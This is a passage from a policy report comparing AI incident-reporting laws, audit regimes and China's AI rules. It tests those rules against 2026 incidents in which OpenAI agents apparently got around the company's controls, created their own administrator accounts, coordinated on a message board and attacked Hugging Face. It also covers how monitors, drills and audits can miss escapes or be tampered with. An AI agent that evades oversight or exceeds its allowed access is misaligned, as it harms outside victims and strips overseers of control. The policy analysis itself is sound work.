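| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in SB 53 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |

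CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, but California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, which for SB 53 was 1 January 2026. The state's annual reports on incidents begin in January 2027. The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the European Commission's *Article 73* shows that the article belongs to the Act's chapter on post-market monitoring, so it may formally apply sooner. Even then, it will have little effect until the law treats some systems as high-risk.

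The deadlines in the table are upper limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Code likewise requires reports "without undue delay".

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that on 4 June an engineer finds enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a model has deceived its developer, and that management formally reaches the same conclusion on 20 June. New York's RAISE Act would require a report by 7 June. California's law does not define "discovering", so the developer might argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 June and had until 5 July. The two reports would then be due 28 days apart, although the stated deadlines differ by only 12 days. The RAISE Act's sponsor apparently intended this difference, since the New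 York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the "reasonable belief" rule among the law's improvements on California's.

None of the deadlines starts when the incident happens, so a company with poor monitoring effectively gets more time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents. SB 53 and RAISE list no such measures, but they require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

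The 24-hour rule in the state laws has a more serious weakness, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose an agent escapes into a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators at any moment. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the developer may have no duty under either law to warn anyone until the agent has hurt a patient. A sensible company would call the hospital at once, but a law on urgent warnings should not depend on companies choosing to give them.

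According to CSIS, the Illinois law and a Massachusetts bill match California's reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger, while a Michigan bill would let the developer decide whether and how to report.

### Who receives the report and who can read it

Under Article 73, the report goes to the market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident occurred. According to Freshfields, if that place is unknown, the draft guidance would use the business location of the company that was using the system. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, the guidance would limit Article 73 reports to violations of fundamental rights, and companies would report everything else under the sector's own rules.

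Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. In California they go to Cal OES, the state's emergency services agency. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive them. In both states, every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, including developers too small to need a safety framework. Members of the public can also file reports, but the two offices only have to review those from developers.

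A single event could require several reports. If an agent deceived its developer, escaped and broke into a bank, the developer might have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within five days and to California within 15 days. Both states let the developer choose a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour warning. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the bank.

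California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will see very little of them. California may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what developers send the AI Office. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

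Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and publishing a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. But confidentiality also prevents other developers from learning from the failure. California will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Anonymising the reports may be difficult because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a state received two reports in a year, it could hardly describe them usefully without revealing who had filed them.

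### What the report must contain

California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's will have the same four. The Code requires much more. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis, which can come later, must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed.

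The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. In September 2025 it also issued a draft template for high-risk systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with the OECD's framework of 29 criteria and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

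| Scheme | What it asks about the system | What it asks about the cause | What it asks about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's form | Whether the developer was using the model internally | No separate question | No separate question |
| European Commission | Product identification, such as a database number, serial number and software version | What went wrong and the likely cause, with a definitive cause in the final report | The type and severity of harm, mainly to users |
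| OECD | How people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Effects on a wide range of groups, including children, trade unions and businesses |
| CSET | Detailed technical documents, such as system cards and datasheets | Detailed categories from the start | Severity, and also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

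These Commission fields probably suit high-risk products better than frontier models, because a serial number makes sense for an X-ray machine but not for a general-purpose model. The OECD's questions about autonomy and interacting systems are more useful for an escaped agent, since several agents may have worked together.

The schemes differ partly because people disagree about what incident reports are for. If reports only need to help an authority decide which events to investigate, California's four items may be enough, and an engineer can complete them quickly. If the authority wants to compare causes across many incidents, it needs standard categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that open questions can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. But a company often cannot say within two days how many people were harmed or why.

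The Code sensibly lets a developer record what it does not yet know and fill the gaps later. California has no equivalent. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to, so its first guess about what happened could remain in the state's file permanently.

The European approach leaves some uncertainty about when an incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" on the Commission's template could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If that took a year, the AI Office would receive about 13 updates, and the full root-cause analysis might arrive up to 60 days after the incident was resolved.

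### Reports filed so far

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published the number of incident reports it has received. Cal OES's portal page explains what people can submit but gives no figures, and the state's first summary is not due until 2027. The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports in some circumstances, but has no such requirement for incident reports.

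This silence could mean that companies have filed detailed reports confidentially, decided that their incidents do not qualify, or ignored the duty to report. The public has learned about the incidents of 2026 mainly from the companies and their victims.

### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. By then OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out.

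| Rule | Would it have covered the access? | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Almost certainly not, since it concerns high-risk systems and incidents in EU countries | None | None |
| EU Code | Probably, if the access was a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| SB 53 | Only if the system deceived OpenAI, or if the access caused injury or catastrophic harm | 16 August | 15 September |
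| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, but the law was not yet in force | 4 August | 3 September |
| OECD | Probably, if the access breached patients' privacy or harmed them in another way | No deadline | No deadline |

Under SB 53, access to millions of medical records would not by itself make an incident reportable. The weights category concerns the model's own weights, and the loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. A privacy breach could fall under the catastrophe category only if it caused enormous damage. The remaining category, deception, depends on what the system did to OpenAI's monitoring, regardless of how sensitive the Australian records were.

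The EU Code comes closest, because its cybersecurity trigger does not expressly require a European victim. Its fundamental rights trigger would help less, because it covers only obligations under EU law, which would not normally protect Australian patients. The OECD's definition refers to "applicable law", which could include Australian privacy rules.

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, a first report on 10 September was too late, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Under California's 15-day deadline, it was in time only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. These deadlines are for reports to authorities in the EU and California. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without telling the Australian government anything, because none of these rules requires a developer to notify a foreign government or the victim.

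As with Hugging Face, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the access, so a stricter reporting deadline would not have removed it. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to become aware of the access. If it had then told Australia within 72 hours, the government would have learned of it after 47 to 77 days instead of 84.

### The same test for Hugging Face

The far more dramatic Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gives similar results. SB 53's loss-of-control category seems to describe exactly what OpenAI's agents did, but no death or bodily injury is known to have followed, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage.

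Whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California therefore depends on the deception category. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls and created their own administrator accounts. OpenAI could argue that breaking through a barrier is not deception, and that the attack happened during an evaluation of hacking. The second argument is weaker than it looks because the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets. A regulator would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can break into a real company unaided seem likely to meet that test, but a court might disagree.

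The Code fits better, since it names cyberattacks and covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. OpenAI might still argue that a research model it never sold in Europe falls outside the Act. A report would have been due on 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The Commission could not yet have enforced the duty, because its powers began on 2 August.

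It might have been more useful to count the reporting deadline from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

Under the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident "could have" happened but did not. A developer must record near misses, but has to include them in a report only when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argue that reporting should be mandatory for near misses and for incidents of any severity.

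The main argument for requiring reports of near misses is that serious incidents are too rare to teach regulators much in time, while near misses often have the same causes. If one escape in 200 ends in serious harm, a law that covers only serious harm will produce one report and leave 199 earlier signs of the same weakness unreported. Problems that look insignificant one at a time can also add up to severe harm, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

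The alert at OpenAI on 27 June came before anyone outside the company had been harmed. A 72-hour rule for near misses would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the agents got back onto the internet, while a 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

Opponents reasonably worry about the burden on companies and authorities, especially if officials must read every report. For example, a developer that runs two million agent tasks a month, with monitors that flag one in 1,000, would have 2,000 alerts to report each month. If each takes half an hour to write up, the developer would need about six full-time staff. If an official spends 15 minutes on each, the authority would need three people for this one company, and an important report might still wait behind more than a thousand others.

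Near misses are also hard to define, because almost any successful attempt to trick a model into giving dangerous advice "could have" led to a serious incident. And a company that monitors its models carefully will find more near misses, so a large number of reports might reflect good monitoring. If regulators or journalists treated a high count as a sign of danger, companies would have a reason to monitor less closely. Aviation has dealt with this partly by separating reports from punishment. In the United States, pilots and controllers report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them, and in many cases filing a report protects them from sanctions for unintentional violations.

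The objection about noise is a convincing reason not to require reports of every alert, but it is much weaker against a short list of specific events. A law could require prompt notice when an agent reaches the internet without permission, takes over an administrator's account or enters another organisation's systems. Even a large developer should have few of these events, and if it has many, the authority ought to know. The developer could report lesser events as monthly totals. California could add these totals to the internal-use summaries it already receives, though this would probably require a change in the law. New York may not need to change its law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency.

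An early report is useful only if somebody acts on it. An official who received four short answers about an odd message board on 30 June would have needed the expertise to ask what the agents were using it for. The duty to report might have helped more simply, by making someone at OpenAI write down whether the event was a near miss, and why, before letting the run continue.

### The gap in US federal law

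Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the United States has no federal law or regulation that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the president, leading AI companies promise to identify and fix safety problems. The accord does not require them to tell a regulator about those problems, and it sets no deadline.

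The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing mechanisms for reporting breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Force is not a regulator, so its recommendations would not be legally binding until someone turned them into enforceable rules. It could still help by agreeing on a single form and a single federal address for reports, so that companies would not have to decide during an incident which agency to call.

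California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer could then follow the federal requirements instead, and breaking them would violate state law. This gives the Force an unusual opportunity, because even a federal guidance document could become binding on developers that chose this route. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities, but California's law does not require one.

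Federal action could also reduce mandatory reporting. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to CSIS. If Congress overrode the incident rules in SB 53 and RAISE without passing its own, American developers would have no AI-specific duty at home to report incidents, however severe.

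## How compliance is checked and enforced

Most duties on frontier developers rely on the developer's own account of its compliance. The developer writes the safety framework, runs the tests and decides whether an event was a critical safety incident. Certification bodies, specialist auditors and public authorities can all check that account, but they examine different things. Certification is the most established of these checks and involves the least testing of the models.

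### How a company gets a certificate

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do that, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A national accreditation body checks that the certification bodies are competent. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 under the service's scheme. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify AI management systems.

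The audit follows the same general procedure as for other management-system standards:

1. The company proposes a scope, meaning the products, teams and sites that the certificate will cover.
2. Auditors review the documents, including the AI policy, the risk process and the statement that lists which controls the company applies. They also check that the company has carried out an internal audit and a management review.
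3. Auditors visit the company, in person or remotely, to interview staff and compare records with the written procedures.
4. The company corrects any major failure. Somebody at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and they reassess the whole system every three years.

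Auditors work from samples because they cannot read everything. If a company has 30 models in scope, they might follow three from the risk assessment to the release decision. They can see whether a manager signed the release and whether a test report existed that day, but they normally do not rerun the test or try to make the model misbehave.

CEPA lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and says that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024, for example, covered four cloud services. A company can truthfully advertise its certification even if the certificate doesn't cover its research models, so a buyer needs to read the scope on the certificate.

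The certificate still gives a bank or hospital choosing a supplier some evidence that an outsider has looked at how the company assigns responsibility and handles risks. But as CEPA points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

### The proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much more intrusive check. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several authors work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties but may also gain work if developers adopt the idea.

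The proposal covers the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it:

- Auditors examine the best-known product and miss a riskier research model or a customer's special version.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer fits the system in use.
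- Each part is safe when tested alone, but the parts are dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm as an agent with many tools.
- Customers' accounts are well protected, but the model weights are not.

The Hugging Face attack shows the risk of auditing the wrong model. The agents ran on a family of research models inside OpenAI, so even an accurate audit of the company's best-selling product in June 2026 could have missed them.

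Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors examine | What they could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, through its normal interface and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, undisclosed systems, differences between documents and practice |
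| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, with partial access to their internals; computing records, past incidents and escalation logs; staff from several departments | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, with full access; any decision or process; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
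| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | The developer kept to an agreed restriction even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor tests a model but mostly takes the company's word about everything else, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certification auditor examines the company's management but does not test the model. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and find out how staff make decisions in practice. These checks would catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but probably not a developer that set out to deceive.

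The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its assessment in January 2026 was that AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 with enough investment. It describes AAL-4, which is meant for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between states, as infeasible at the time.

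Audit results also go out of date, sometimes before the next yearly surveillance visit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one fails. They propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and starting a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

### Testing an incident plan

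An auditor can check in an afternoon that an incident response plan exists, but testing whether it works takes longer. The table shows how an auditor might test it.

| Part of the plan | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a run | The plan names the on-call engineer | In an unannounced drill at night, that engineer stops a run without having to wake an executive |
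| Detection | The plan describes the monitors | The auditor plants a harmless imitation of an escape and measures the time until somebody notices |
| Classification | The plan has a severity scale | Another engineer grades a sample of old alerts without seeing the first decision, and the auditor compares the two |
| Containment | The plan says that staff will stop every copy of the model | The auditor compares the list of copies that staff stopped with the computing records |
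| Notification | The plan has a list of contacts | Staff reach the right people and write an accurate first report within the legal deadline, with facts still missing |
| Restart | The plan sets conditions | The auditor picks a past restart and asks for the evidence that the company had met them |

The clock in a drill should start at the planted event rather than the alert, so that it includes the time before anyone noticed. In the Hugging Face attack, an auditor who timed only OpenAI's response would have thought the company fast, although detection took far longer than the response. The clock for containment should run until staff have stopped the last copy of the model.

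Auditors who review old alerts should also concentrate on those that staff explained away, because a random sample of all alerts can easily miss the wrongly dismissed ones. If a developer had 400 alerts in a year and wrongly dismissed four, an auditor who reads 20 at random has only about a 19% chance of seeing any of the four. But if staff dismissed all four as a normal part of some evaluation, and closed only 40 alerts for that reason, an auditor who reads 20 of those 40 at random has about a 95% chance. OpenAI's missed warning of 27 June was dismissed for the same reason.

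Drills have limits too. Even if staff caught ten out of ten planted escapes, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Staff may also behave differently if they suspect a drill, and a planted escape will probably resemble methods the company already knows about.

The AAL-2 review of escalation logs and past incidents would cover part of this table. A drill would cover more, but the auditor would need a benchmark for the results. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the new Illinois law set no maximum time for detecting or containing an incident, so the benchmark would have to come from the developer's own plan. An auditor can test very little if that plan says only that the developer will respond "promptly".

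### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require auditors to read sensitive files at its offices and take no copies.

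In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, so officials may know less about the developer than the auditor it hired.

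The Illinois audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks. Incident reporting is in a different section, which sets a deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. (CSIS's comparison listed the deadline as 15 days.) An auditor could therefore check whether staff followed the framework's incident procedures without having to check whether the company told the state on time. However, Illinois will accept a federal scheme as a substitute only if that scheme includes audits of incident reporting.

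A larger limit is that Illinois requires auditors to check only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, calls the first check "compliance assurance" and the second "adequacy assurance". If a framework allowed the release of any model that breaks into fewer than 19 of 20 test networks, an auditor could approve a developer that released a model that breaks into 18.

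ARI would have the government set minimum standards and would never let private auditors judge adequacy. This division seems right in principle, because how much danger the public should accept is a political question. ARI also thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. They would need to be very good, but the federal centre for AI standards currently has a small budget.

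### Voluntary checks in California and Washington

California chose a softer approach. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets up "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the bill as chapter 178 of the year's statutes.

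The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and when they should lose that status. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers do not have to use these auditors, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

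Developers may still have a reason to commission an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A good report could help show that the developer took care, while a critical report that managers ignored could help show that it did not.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, asks for an auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

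- Technical controls inside the company, which should among other things keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

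The board committee could be a real improvement because directors can overrule the manager in charge of a launch, while an auditor who reports only to that manager has little influence. However, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. One company could commission months of work at AAL-2 and another a two-week test, and both could say they had kept their promise.

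*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The accord contains no penalty for a company that does none of these things.

### Powers and penalties

The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers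 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
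| Illinois law | Illinois's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certification body | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| White House accord | Nobody | None |

A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The $1 million maximum in SB 53 is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The state penalties look too small to deter a company that expects to earn billions from an early release, although prosecutors might allege several violations at once and the bad publicity could cost more than the fine. In Illinois, a developer that skipped its first audit would risk a penalty about as large as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

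The state laws at least cover a wide range of failures. In Illinois, these include a company failing to report an incident, not hiring an auditor, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or violating its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, so a victim such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty against a frontier developer under these rules, so nobody yet knows how a court will interpret terms such as "materially false or misleading". The rules are new, and investigations of this kind usually take many months.

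The federal government may already be using less formal pressure. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. If so, this affects developers far more than a $1 million fine would, but companies cannot prepare to meet criteria they do not know, and the public cannot tell whether the criteria concern safety.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

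Critics of process audits argue that companies learn to produce whatever auditors look for. A developer can hire people to write policies, hold review meetings and file minutes while its engineers work as before. The incentive to do this is strongest where the company pays the auditor and the auditor works from documents. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, also worry that the ones they propose could become a "checkbox exercise".

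In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, that supports part of this charge. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

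Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, much like the usual system in Gujarat. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want the developer to rehire it next year. Under ARI's plan, the government would eventually assign one auditor and the developer would choose another, which would also let officials compare their findings. The comparison with Gujarat is limited because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while two honest auditors might disagree about whether a manager was "empowered".

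The best argument for paperwork is that it makes failures traceable. OpenAI could reconstruct its decision of 27 June because it had kept records. Dated records also make lying riskier. If a developer publicly says it tests every model for cyberattack capabilities before release, and its files show that it skipped one, a prosecutor has a fairly simple case.

Bad judgment is harder to punish because the Illinois ban on misleading statements exempts statements that are reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely and reasonably believed a weak filter worked would probably avoid a penalty, even if its records clearly documented the mistake. Managers may also write less down to reduce the legal risk, although a certification auditor should object if required records are missing.

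Records can be false, and insiders are often the only people who know. Brundage argues that strong whistleblower protection would make an absence of reports more informative, since outsiders could expect to hear about flagrant violations eventually. Illinois and California protect employees who report dangers, but DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act does not. The Illinois protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the agents' message board might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

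## How China sets safety and incident requirements

In the United States and the EU, frontier developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, and authorities later check whether the developers followed them. China's main check comes before release. A company must usually register a chatbot or similar service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. Chinese officials therefore have a power over releases that no American state has, but they use it mainly to control what models produce, and much less to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

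### Who decides

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Its main rules for chatbots and image generators are in the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually translated as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Six other bodies agreed to the rules, including the police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The industry ministry also runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, through which it has issued warnings about AI agents.

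TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, writes much of the technical detail, often with CNCERT, the national emergency team for computer networks. Research institutes test models and propose methods. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these institutes, the government-affiliated CAICT, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two of them high-risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to what American developers test for.

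The companies these rules cover also help write them, so industry influence on standards is a concern in China as well as in the international committees. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to China's main AI safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI applications, has Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and two state-owned banks among its drafters.

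### How a recommended standard gains force

The prefix "GB" marks a Chinese national standard as mandatory, and "GB/T" marks it as recommended. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, but the main standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended. The official text of the latter, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It has chapters on training data, the model and the provider's safeguards, and an appendix on how to carry out the assessment.

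The registration requirement gives providers a strong reason to follow this standard. The 2023 measures require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and GB/T 45654 sets out what a provider should be able to show. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must first document that its training data complied with the rules, that its staff followed the rules for labelling data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks. A company could in theory make its case another way, but few would want to risk delaying a launch to do so.

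Harmonised standards in the EU work somewhat similarly, since following a voluntary text is the easiest way to satisfy a binding rule. However, a developer that follows the EU Code sends the AI Office a report on its model but does not need approval to launch, whereas a provider in China may be unable to launch without registration. After launch, the Chinese authorities can inspect the service, order corrections, and suspend it if the provider refuses to make them.

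It is less clear how strictly officials apply the standard. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a translation with a short introduction, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A pre-launch assessment also becomes less informative each time the provider changes the model.

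China can draft guidance quickly. TC260 published a draft guide on emergency response for generative AI in December 2024 and the final version nine months later. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, but this comparison somewhat overstates TC260's speed, because its guide is not a full standard and the nine months exclude the work before the first public draft.

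### Which documents are binding

| Document | Issued by | Legal force | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | Binding | No specific test |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Cyberspace Administration | Binding | Severity grades for damage to networks, data and services |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | National legislature | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
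| GB/T 45654-2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration | Recommended, but important for registration | Mostly content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 and CNCERT | Guidance | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control |
| Emergency response guide for generative AI (2025) | TC260 | Guidance | Cyberattack, model tampering and other incidents |
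| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary model for developers | Thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Industry bodies | Voluntary promises | Testing before release, and misuse in "frontier fields" |

The binding documents contain little about catastrophic risk, and the documents that discuss it in detail are voluntary. A February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements instructed providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks listed in the final standard do not include any of these.

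#### Framework 2.0

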